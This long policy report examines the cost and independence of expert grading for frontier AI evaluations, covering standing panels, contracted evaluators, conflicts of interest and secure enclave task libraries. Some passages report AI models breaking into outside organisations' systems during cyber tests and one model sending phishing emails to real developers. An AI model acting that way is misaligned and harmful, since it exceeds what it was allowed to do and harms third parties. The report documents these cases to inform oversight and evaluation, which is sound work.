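Expanding the panel from 88 members to 198 costs about $4 million a year if the institute pays for idle hours, but only about $400,000 if it pays retainers. A large panel of experts who mostly do other work is therefore much better value than a small one that is always at work. This depends on experts agreeing to drop their other work at short notice for a retainer of $300 a month, and some would want more.

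Retaining a panel of 132 experts in each of four fields would cost about $11.4 million a year. That is more than CAISI's reported budget, but less than a fifth of AISI's at recent exchange rates. AISI could afford the panels, so finding 132 suitable people in each field might be a larger obstacle.

### How scarce the experts are, and what to pay them

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the people who can write good tests for advanced AI are scarce, and that the market may pay them less than their work is worth to the public. They start from the individual test question, whose power to tell systems apart they write as:

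D = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the leading systems. The function φ is largest when θ equals c and shrinks as the gap between them grows, because a question that every system passes, or every system fails, doesn't help distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their systems already know the question or have trained for it. As c rises, only the hardest questions remain useful.

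Few people can write such questions, because they have to know the field, handle cases that no rule covers, understand how AI systems fail and know how to design a test. Esposito and Zhang call these people the "evaluative 1%" and argue that ten thousand less expert people could not replace a hundred of them.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that private companies spend too little on tests and that public institutes should make up the difference. Regulators, buyers and the public all benefit from a good test, but whoever pays for it receives only part of that benefit. A company that receives a quarter of the benefit will stop investing when another dollar brings it less than a dollar, although that dollar would still bring the public nearly four.

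Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. Its records cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The quarter with the hardest tasks and the rarest qualifications earned 35 to 50% more, while people on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. The gap between the hardest and easiest tasks remained after they allowed for field, qualifications and experience.

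This is decent evidence of scarcity, though weaker than it looks, because people who would earn less on the platform than in their main job have little reason to join it. It doesn't show that experts are underpaid. That depends on what their work is worth to the public, which Esposito and Zhang list as an unanswered question. Their model also predicts that companies buy too few hours of expert work, which is different from paying too little for each hour.

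The data come from people who write and review tasks for a commercial platform, and grading on a panel takes a somewhat different skill. Graders don't have to invent a problem that the best systems can't solve, so more people can probably grade a difficult task than write one, though how many more is unknown. The sample also has no separate figures for virologists or specialists in industrial control systems.

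If the premium does carry over, an expert who earns $150 an hour in a main job would expect about $200 to $225 for the hardest grading, and the illustrative grading bill would rise from $198,000 to between $267,000 and $297,000. Public pay scales often don't go that high. Many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's column. Some people will accept less for work they think important, but an institute can't count on finding them in every field it needs.

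A public institute can also lose the people it has trained. AISI's leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and people can also move from the institute to AI companies. Someone who knows how an institute grades dangerous work is valuable to a company whose systems it will grade. Other public bodies also compete for experts. The UK's October 2026 budget included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will presumably recruit from the same pool of biologists as a grading panel.

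Part-time membership solves some of this. Members keep their main salaries, and the institute pays them as contractors instead of fitting them into a civil-service grade. But some members will have their main jobs at developers or at companies that work for developers.

### Money that ends with the project

A panel also needs lasting funding. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that project funding can pay for a good evaluation but can't maintain the capacity to repeat it. The 12 evaluation projects they examined in Africa from 2022 to 2025 all relied on resources with an end date. One project, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. None had all three of a permanent team, its own computing and a multi-year mandate.

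This proves little by itself, because Adan and colleagues looked for documented projects, which by definition end. They also had no comparison group of evaluators with permanent funding, and two of the 12 projects ran no AI models. They describe their sample as a map of visible arrangements, not a census.

The second set of cases is more useful because it consists of standing institutes. The international network of AI safety institutes published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years. It wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. There is also no record that Canada, a much richer country, ran one. An institute with permanent experts may therefore still be unable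 to decide what they grade if it depends on others for computing and access.

AISI fits the argument, since it has a multi-year budget and tests one system after another. But it also has formal agreements with developers and far more money than the African projects, so its record can't show how much the length of its funding contributed.

The case for long-term funding of a grading panel is easier to make from the costs. If each new member needs 40 hours of training at $150 an hour, an institute that hired 33 people to grade for 40 hours each in a single evaluation would spend $198,000 on training, as much as on the grading itself, including any allowance for adjudication. A standing panel of 132 would cost $792,000 to train, but that comes to $22,000 per system if the panel grades 36 systems over three years. Clearances and known cases also cost most at the start and become cheaper with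 use, so a funder who pays for one evaluation at a time has to pay for them, and for training, each time.

### When the graders know the developers

In a small field, most of the experts have ties to the companies they would judge. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations themselves, say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. They cite research that found the two groups share friends, professional circles and ideas about which risks matter. The danger is a "monoculture", in which graders agree because they think alike.

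Averaging the scores of more graders doesn't remove an error they all share. A standing panel may have more shared errors than most groups of graders, because its members train on the same samples and then work together for years.

The third joint testing exercise may be an example. Its automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute worked on the Kiswahili material but did not control the scoring tools, and India had no institute in the network. The people most likely to notice the faults therefore had the least say over the tools, though Adan and colleagues can't show that this caused the poor scoring.

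Recusal deals with the plainest conflicts, but in a small field it can remove much of the panel. If four in ten members have a tie to the developer under test, a panel of 132 shrinks to 79 and needs 25 days instead of 15 to grade a system. The members who step aside may also be those who know most about how such systems fail. Some conflicts, such as a friendship or the hope of a job, are harder to check than share ownership. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure political or ideological conflicts.

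An institute could recruit more widely, for instance from hospital laboratories, industry and universities abroad. That would widen the range of views, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend mixed teams for related reasons. But security clearance is harder to get for foreign experts. The institute could have uncleared members grade harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and keep a smaller cleared group for the rest. The value of the stand-in grades would then depend on how well the stand-ins represent the dangerous task.

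Kalkar and colleagues also propose proficiency tests like those in forensic science, where examiners unknowingly receive test cases among their ordinary work. An accredited outside body would run the tests, and evaluators would renew their certificates periodically. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators or accredits the bodies that would certify them.

The tests also work less well when each case takes hours. An institute needs 14 planted cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake by a poor grader who gets one case in five wrong. But a careful grader who gets one in 20 wrong has a 51% chance of making at least one mistake in the same 14 cases, so the institute would still find it hard to tell the two apart. At four hours each, those cases would cost $8,400 per member and $1.1 million for a panel of 132, almost half of what the panel spends on real grading in a year.

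A more practical approach would be to plant two cases per member and assess the panel as a whole. That costs about $158,000 and gives 264 results. If the cases are varied enough, the results would show whether the panel is generally too lenient or too harsh, though they would reveal little about any one member.

However, known cases need correct answers, and experts in difficult fields may disagree on them. If the panel's own senior members set the answers, newcomers will score better for sharing those members' blind spots. The most reliable known cases are those with a physical result, such as a laboratory protocol that somebody has tried. Few such cases will exist, especially for dangerous work.

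### What a government can do to its own panel

A government that pays for a panel can also cut the panel's budget. AISI's planned budget stays at £60 million a year through 2029/30, so inflation will reduce what it buys. At 2% inflation, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 prices. The extra £120 million more than makes up for that loss, but it came after months of alarm over security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A panel takes a long time to build, so it can't rely on funding that arrives only after something has gone wrong.

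Governments can redirect money without announcing a cut. DSIT treats its published figures as a guide and can move funds away from programmes that don't deliver what it expects. Priorities can change even faster. The US institute helped lead the first joint test in November 2024 but took no part in the third in July 2025, and later that year the network dropped "AI Safety" from its name. Adan and colleagues don't give a reason for the absence. But according to Mint's column, President Trump has since called fears about AI's risks a hoax, and a government that takes this view has little reason to pay experts to look for those risks.

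In New York, by contrast, private donors fund the centre alongside the state. This gives it some protection if a future governor loses interest. But it also makes the centre dependent on Secunda, who led the founding gift and chairs the board of the consortium that supplies the computing.

Withheld results are harder to detect than a budget cut. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's column, and developers give AISI access voluntarily, so both the government and the developers have some influence over what the public learns. Secrecy is often justified when the work could help an attacker, but the same rules could be used to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

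Kalkar and colleagues propose that every IVO evaluation produce a public statement in a fixed form, giving the result, what the evaluators tested and the limits of the finding. A panel could do the same and also report how many graders dissented. The full report would go to the developer and an oversight body. If publication is automatic, a minister can suppress a result only by openly breaking a rule.

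They also suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that licenses and oversees IVOs from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and note that the body need not be part of government. This kind of independence would make it easier for a panel to pay market rates and publish unwelcome grades. But the panel might lose some of what makes a public institute useful, including security clearances and access to classified information and experts from other agencies.

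A panel could stay inside government and still give its members some protection from dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, offers a model. A trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end one early. A government could appoint such trustees for a grading panel so ministers could not dismiss a grader over an awkward result. But the Oversight Board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust, and a government would likewise control the panel's next budget.

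## Contracted evaluators and networks of paid experts

An institute that can't build a standing panel, or can't keep one busy, can buy grading from an organisation that already employs or knows the right experts. Developers also buy grading from these organisations.

### From the client to the grader

The client hires a lead contractor and agrees with it on the abilities to test, the deadline and the rules on secrecy. The lead contractor writes tasks or adapts existing ones, provides secure computers to run them on and finds the graders. Some graders are on its staff, and others are vetted professionals in its network, who have other jobs and grade for a fee. It can also pass work to subcontractors with networks of their own. The lead contractor combines everyone's grades in a report to the client.

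A client that hires a contractor avoids the cost of keeping experts available, because the contractor can spread that cost over several clients. The panel of 132 graders in the previous section costs about $260,000 per system in fees, retainers and training if it grades 12 systems a year for three years. Experts' fees are $198,000 of this, so a contractor that pays the same fees is cheaper if it adds less than 31% to them. An institute that tests only three systems a year, and wants the results just as quickly, would pay about $444,000 per system for its own panel, so a contractor could charge it twice the experts' fees and still be cheaper.

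Contracting therefore suits occasional buyers best. It does less to shorten queues, because a contractor's clients all want its graders at once when rival developers release systems in the same week.

### Specialists, data companies and consultancies

Specialist evaluators know one kind of risk well. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what AI systems can do in biology, and Irregular, which has worked with AISI, hosts cyberattack tests for developers. Specialists tend to be small. Irregular has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, though investors valued it at $450 million. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole evaluation field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The field can grow quickly when it gets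 funding. Vals AI, which tests AI on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC (2026).

Companies that recruit experts to produce training data have much larger networks. Scale AI is the best known, and micro1, whose pay records the previous section discussed, is another. They already find, vet and pay professionals in many fields, often to judge an AI's answers. A client could get graders from them within days, but many of their other customers develop the systems those graders would judge.

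Large consultancies such as Accenture can supply project managers, lawyers and hundreds of staff, which a company of 35 people can't. Anthropic chose Accenture partly because it knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge helps in judging an AI's work for an insurer or a bank, but a consultancy that has to judge a virology protocol will probably need to hire the same few virologists as other evaluators.

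### What developers want from a contractor

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that its members give to outsiders:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own evaluation. The outsider might rerun tests whose results fell close to a danger threshold, examine whether a test measures what the developer claims, or look for gaps in the argument that leads from the results to a decision.
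- **Robustness** means testing the system with methods that the outsider chooses, including attempts to get round its safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance by designing a biology test for the developer's internal use.

The same virologist could do any of these jobs, but only confirmation and robustness give the public an independent check. A contract should therefore state which job it covers. A contractor that helped to design a test shouldn't later confirm it, because it would be judging its own work.

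In practice, supplementation is already hard to distinguish from independent assessment. In November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Goodfire will publish findings, but the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is therefore largely supplementation, although OpenAI announced it as part of a programme of independent assessment.

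The Frontier Model Forum also wants outsiders to receive only the information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they receive any. For expert grading, this has to include the system's logs and computing budget, because without them a grader can't tell whether the system failed only because its budget was too small. The Forum accepts that nobody has yet settled how to fund the work.

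### What clients have bought so far

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute and Scale's research arm would develop the tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and decide whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities, but it did not publish a price.

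The agreement was more like a licence than a purchase of expert grading. The planned subjects were mathematics, reasoning and coding, where programs can check many of the answers. Because sharing results was optional, a developer could withhold a bad one.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. An AI developer therefore owned almost half of the first authorised outside evaluator within five months of its appointment. CAISI has contracted SecureBio for biological evaluations.

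The European Union's AI Office bought more specialised help through a €9.08 million tender, split into six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of risk, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. Bids closed on 25 August 2025, and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The work described in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice includes workshops to model each risk, and new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission.

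FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work on threat models, tests, attempts to make models misbehave and briefings for the Commission. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026).

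The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* values the CBRN lot at €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year for a group of six organisations. If the group spent all of this on grading, it could afford about three evaluations a year the size of this report's example. The money is enough to build tests and use them occasionally, but not enough for routine expert grading of every major system.

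On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and their safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. Faculty's staff will be embedded evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's annual budget. But the figure isn't a contract price, and it covers building capacity as well as evaluating models. The deal isn't exclusive on either side, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes, so Accenture can offer the same service to Anthropic's competitors.

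### What contractors gain by pleasing the client

A contractor depends on clients who come back, and a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Suppose a contractor makes a profit of $40,000 on one evaluation and expects 12 more from the same developer over three years. If a damning report lowers the chance of keeping that business by 25 percentage points, it costs the contractor $120,000 in expected profit:

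0.25 × 12 × $40,000 = $120,000

That is three times what the contractor earned from the evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry with CNBC, asking whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Freedman told CNBC that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". Both described a risk rather than a case they had seen.

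The pressure is strongest when the developer under test is also the client, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A government client reduces the pressure but can't remove it if the contractor also wants work from developers. SecureBio, for example, has contracts with the Commission and CAISI and also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Concern about leaks could make contractors more dependent on individual developers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

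A client can weaken the incentive by signing a contract for a fixed term, say three years, that it can neither end because of a finding nor renew immediately. The contractor then has no renewal to protect. Each change of contractor means training another 33 graders, which adds $5,500 per evaluation if the contractor does 36 evaluations in its term. The client also risks three years with a mediocre contractor. If the contract allows dismissal for poor quality, someone other than the client should judge the quality, or the client could use that clause to punish a finding.

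### Paying by the hour or by the job

Contractors that charge by the hour earn more when grading takes longer. If the average grading in the illustrative evaluation took five hours instead of four, the bill would rise from $198,000 to $247,500, and the client would struggle to tell whether the extra hour had improved the grades.

A fixed fee gives graders a reason to rush. At $600 per submission, a grader who finishes in two hours instead of four earns $300 an hour instead of $150. A hurried grader might miss a hidden fault in polished work, or give up on a strange-looking answer that would have worked. Some might let an AI do the reading, as even careful investigators do when they have too much material. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI spent six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents. They said so openly, which graders paid by the job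 have less reason to do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

A reasonable compromise is to pay by the hour up to a limit, and set the limit after timing a few gradings. The client can then have another contractor regrade 10% of the work. For the illustrative evaluation of 300 gradings, this means regrading 30 at $600 each, for $18,000.

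Experts on GDPval, the test of professional work described earlier, agreed with each other only 71% of the time. At that rate, about nine of the 30 repeated grades would differ even if everyone had worked carefully. The client should therefore ask for a written reason with every grade, which adds $11,250 at 15 minutes per reason. A reason that identifies the exact step where a protocol fails is some evidence that the grader read the protocol. It's weaker evidence if an AI could have written the reason, so the contract should require graders to declare any use of AI.

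### Selling to the company under evaluation

A company that sells training data to a developer has two reasons to grade that developer's system wrongly. It may grade too generously to keep a customer, or too harshly because a low score in chemistry, for example, helps it sell more chemistry data. The client can't correct the scores for this bias because it doesn't know which motive is stronger.

The tests can also leak. An expert who writes training examples for a developer and later grades its system may teach the system what graders look for, even if they never copy a test question.

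Accenture's conflict comes from a different product, its service helping businesses adopt Anthropic's AI system, Claude. A finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt that business. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Accenture nine months before the evaluation deal. Under it, the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NPR pointed out that neither company's press release about the evaluation deal addressed the possible conflict.

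On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. Its minimum conditions, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic uses a different test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture might pass that test because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, while a small nonprofit might not be.

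Accenture is large enough to survive the loss, but its size gives less protection to the people who write the report, because the manager responsible for selling Claude would still have good reason to complain to colleagues at Faculty. The letter's stricter condition is therefore better for a developer's only evaluator. It matters less if several evaluators assess the same things and at least one has no other business with the developer.

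The stricter condition would exclude data companies and most consultancies from a field that already has few suppliers. A client that then had to train 33 new graders would pay a one-time $198,000, plus the cost of finding them.

Keeping the data companies' networks and barring only the individual graders from training work for the same developer would add to the cost, because the experts would want compensation for the lost work. If each of 33 graders gives up ten hours a month at $150 an hour, replacing their income costs $594,000 a year. Spread over 12 evaluations, that adds 25% to each grading bill.

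Disclosure costs almost nothing by comparison. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest. The answers help readers decide how far to trust a result, although they don't remove the conflict.

### Finding out who did the grading

The EU's CBRN group shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for what. FAR.AI describes GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, while SecureBio calls the same three organisations members of the consortium. A consortium member is normally responsible to the client, and a subcontractor to the company that hired it. Neither description identifies who will grade a particular answer.

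Each extra company also takes a share of the money. If a client pays $150 an hour and the lead contractor and subcontractor each keep 20% of what they receive, the grader gets $96. The client may believe it is paying for a specialist when the last company in the chain can afford only a recent graduate.

The remedy is a register that records every grader's qualifications, employer and ties to developers. Each grade would carry a code so that the client could trace it to a person. If checking each entry takes two hours, a register of 33 graders costs $9,900. The published report would describe the graders without naming them.

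The register would be sensitive because it would name people who know how to judge work on weapons. It also shouldn't go to the developer under test, which could use it to keep strict graders away. That risk is plausible, since Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams. It would be better for a safety institute to keep the register, provided the institute has no stake in the result.

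### Who answers for an accident

In 2026, AI models from four developers broke into the systems of outside organisations during cyber tests that Irregular ran. Irregular says the same fault in its test environment caused all the breaches. The table combines the accounts in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

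| Developer | What its models broke into | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | End of July |
| OpenAI | A website with the same name as the intended target | By 7 August |
| Meta | An outside company's service | First week of August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September |

Irregular was responsible for the test environment, which was connected to the internet, although the models had been told it wasn't. It's less clear how much blame the developers share. According to Martin, OpenAI attributed its case to a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic spoke of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In Constantin's account, OpenAI also cited a misunderstanding. The wording matters because a misunderstanding involves both companies, unlike a misconfiguration, which can be one company's mistake. The developers had also chosen Irregular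 and given it models that were meant to break into systems in these tests, and they could have checked the environment first.

It was even less clear who was responsible for telling the public. Irregular informed all four developers in late July, and each made its own announcement. On 7 August Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular had told Google by then, but the public heard nothing about Google's models for another six weeks. A contractor usually owes its clients confidentiality, so Irregular may not have been free to answer. Contracts should set a deadline, such as 72 hours, for telling the victims and a public authority, and should state that confidentiality doesn't override it. Giving notice costs little, though it may expose both companies to lawsuits.

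Nobody has settled who would pay for serious damage. A contract can make the contractor liable, but that helps a victim only if the contractor has the money. Irregular has raised $80 million, and a breach at a hospital or a bank could cost more than a company of that size can pay. When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it said that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility, but that statement of principle doesn't establish whom a victim could sue. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 cases of lost control, the best known of which is the Hugging Face incident. Irregular wasn't involved in that incident, so a ruling on it would do little to show how a developer and a contractor should divide the damages.

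The simplest rule would make the developer liable to outsiders who are harmed and let it recover money from the contractor afterwards. Victims would then have one company to pursue, usually the richer one, and developers would have a reason to inspect their contractors. However, developers would probably demand more control over tests, including those meant to be independent. An institute that is the client and chooses the environment itself should carry the liability or insure against it. Insurers have few past claims to base premiums on, so cover may be expensive at first.

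Security standards also need to cover risks to people outside the test. The Forum sensibly requires evaluators to prove they can protect information. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. But in the Irregular cases, the tests themselves put outsiders at risk. Before a dangerous test, two independent engineers could spend two days inspecting the environment. At $150 an hour each, this would cost $4,800, or about 2% of the illustrative grading bill. Someone also has to watch outgoing traffic during the run and be able to stop it, which costs more for end-to-end tasks because they can last for days.

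A second supplier would limit how far one mistake can spread, since a single company's error reached four developers here. But the client would have to pay for two environments. Moving the tests to a public institute wouldn't remove the risk. In a separate case, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model sent phishing emails to real software developers.

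## Shared secure libraries of long tasks

Institutes and contractors both spend expert time writing tasks, and they often need similar ones. A shared secure library would hold long tasks that several evaluators could use and that developers could not study in advance. Evaluators already reuse some of one another's work. The UK and US institutes both used tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

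### What evaluators would share

An entry in the library would start with the task and its environment, meaning the files, software and simulated networks the AI works with. The environment has to be shared with the task because a change of software can change the scores. When METR (2026) moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

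The entry would also contain the rubric and some work already graded by experts, so that new graders can see how strictly to apply the rubric. Finally, it would give the time skilled people need for the task. To measure this, METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). If one person needs 8 hours and another 18, the result is √(8 × 18) = 12 hours. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because someone who does such work every day would start out knowing more about it.

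### From deposit to retirement

A writer deposits a task and declares who paid for it and who has seen it. Two people who had no part in writing it then test it. One does the whole task from the instructions alone, which shows whether they are clear and how long the work takes. The other looks for loopholes, such as an answer left in the files. In *Bounty*, an early call for tasks, METR similarly aimed for failures to reflect a lack of ability rather than a bug or an unfair obstacle.

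The organisation that runs the library (the host) then classifies the task by how much harm it could cause if stolen. The class determines where the host stores the task's files and who may open them.

When an evaluator wants to test a system, the host draws tasks at random, for instance 20 out of 100, so that nobody can pick the favourable ones. It runs them in a sealed environment and saves everything the system does. Each grader receives only the submissions they have to score. The host also logs who opened each file and counts every run, including any a developer abandons.

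A task should leave the library when it leaks, when nearly every new system passes it, or when reviewers find a fault they can't repair. The host can publish harmless retired tasks as examples or use them to train graders.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

The host could run the model on its own computers, but it would need a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unprotected weights to keep a test secret.

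The developer could instead run the tasks itself and promise not to keep them. As a compromise, many evaluators keep the task on their own computers and send prompts to the developer's. This protects a long task less than it seems to, because the developer receives every prompt in readable form, and over many hours an agent may send the model most of the files it has been given. *Position* (2025) argues that existing methods of external evaluation do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular.

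Under the third arrangement, the two sides share a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

| Arrangement | Who could copy the task | Who could copy the model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs the model | Host | Host and developer | Developers rarely hand over weights |
| Developer runs the tasks | Host and developer | Developer | Evaluators have to rely on a promise |
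| Both use an enclave | Host | Developer | Pilots have used only short prompts |

An enclave evaluation has five steps:

1. One side rents the computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Both sides check that the fingerprints match the software they agreed on.
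3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the tasks, both through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the evaluation, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

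To spy on the evaluation, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together.

### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, ran a first trial in 2024 with staff of AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computing took just over one of those minutes.

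In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial with real secrets on both sides (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons consortium's safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, so human graders can work with enclaves.

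However, the protection was weaker than in the design. AVERI accepted that it could neither inspect all of Gemini's code nor hold it to the approved list, because part of the code was proprietary. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI therefore had to place considerable trust in Google, the company it was hiding the prompts from.

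Long tasks would be harder to protect. An enclave is secure because nothing leaves it except the agreed result, but an agent that browses the web or rents computers has to send messages out, and a search query can reveal the task. Open Philanthropy lists models that use outside tools among the open questions. The host could copy useful web pages into the enclave, but the agent would then face a restriction that a real attacker doesn't.

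Size is another difficulty. The pilot used one processor, but the largest models need many, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations of protected computing and production systems "substantial". Enclaves slow the work by less than 5%, which is a minor problem. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review take far more effort.

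Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy for this work, and NIST, CAISI's parent body, is also working with OpenMined. But an evaluator who needs to run week-long tasks now can't rely on enclaves and will have to combine the middle course with a strict contract.

### How few long tasks there are

METR's collection of software and research tasks shows how scarce long tasks are. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only five would take 16 hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The number of tasks of eight hours or more had risen from 14 in the previous version, but the number of those with measured times had fallen from six to five.

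The extra tasks still made the results more precise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 320 minutes. The upper end of the plausible range was 4.4 times the estimate with the old collection and 2.3 times with the new one. But METR also said the latest models could already do most of the new collection, and models have improved a great deal since.

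Newer tasks are longer. MirrorCode, a benchmark whose early results METR published in April 2026, includes coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In one of them, an agent successfully rewrote a program of 16,000 lines. A computer can do much of the scoring for a rewriting task because the original program can supply the correct output. A research plan or laboratory protocol has no original to compare it with, so a long task in those fields also needs a rubric and graders.

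### What tasks and human times cost

METR used to buy tasks from the public at $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete them. It had paid out more than $100,000 before it stopped taking submissions in November 2024. At $300 an hour, $100,000 buys 333 hours of tasks, or about 20 tasks of 16 hours. The Remote Labor Index paid an average of only $41 for each finished project, but freelancers had already done that work for someone else. Suitable cyberattack or virology tasks are unlikely to be available that way.

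Paying writers per hour of task difficulty also gives them a reason to exaggerate how long their tasks take. The library should therefore base their pay on the times its own testers measure.

Measuring that time is expensive because many people fail. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR recorded people at work and paid them bonuses, but only 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded. METR estimated the time by hand for tasks where nobody succeeded. At that success rate, two successful attempts at a 16-hour task need about 62 hours of work on average, or about $9,400 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be higher, because people probably fail more often at longer tasks, or lower, because some give up early.

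Donors can pay for new collections of tasks. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million and wanted tasks that would take leading experts days or more. But such grants last six months to two years, and tasks become less useful for testing over time.

### Keeping the library fresh

As an illustration, take a library of 100 tasks that retires a quarter of them each year and spends 80 expert hours on writing and testing each replacement:

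25 × 80 = 2,000 hours a year

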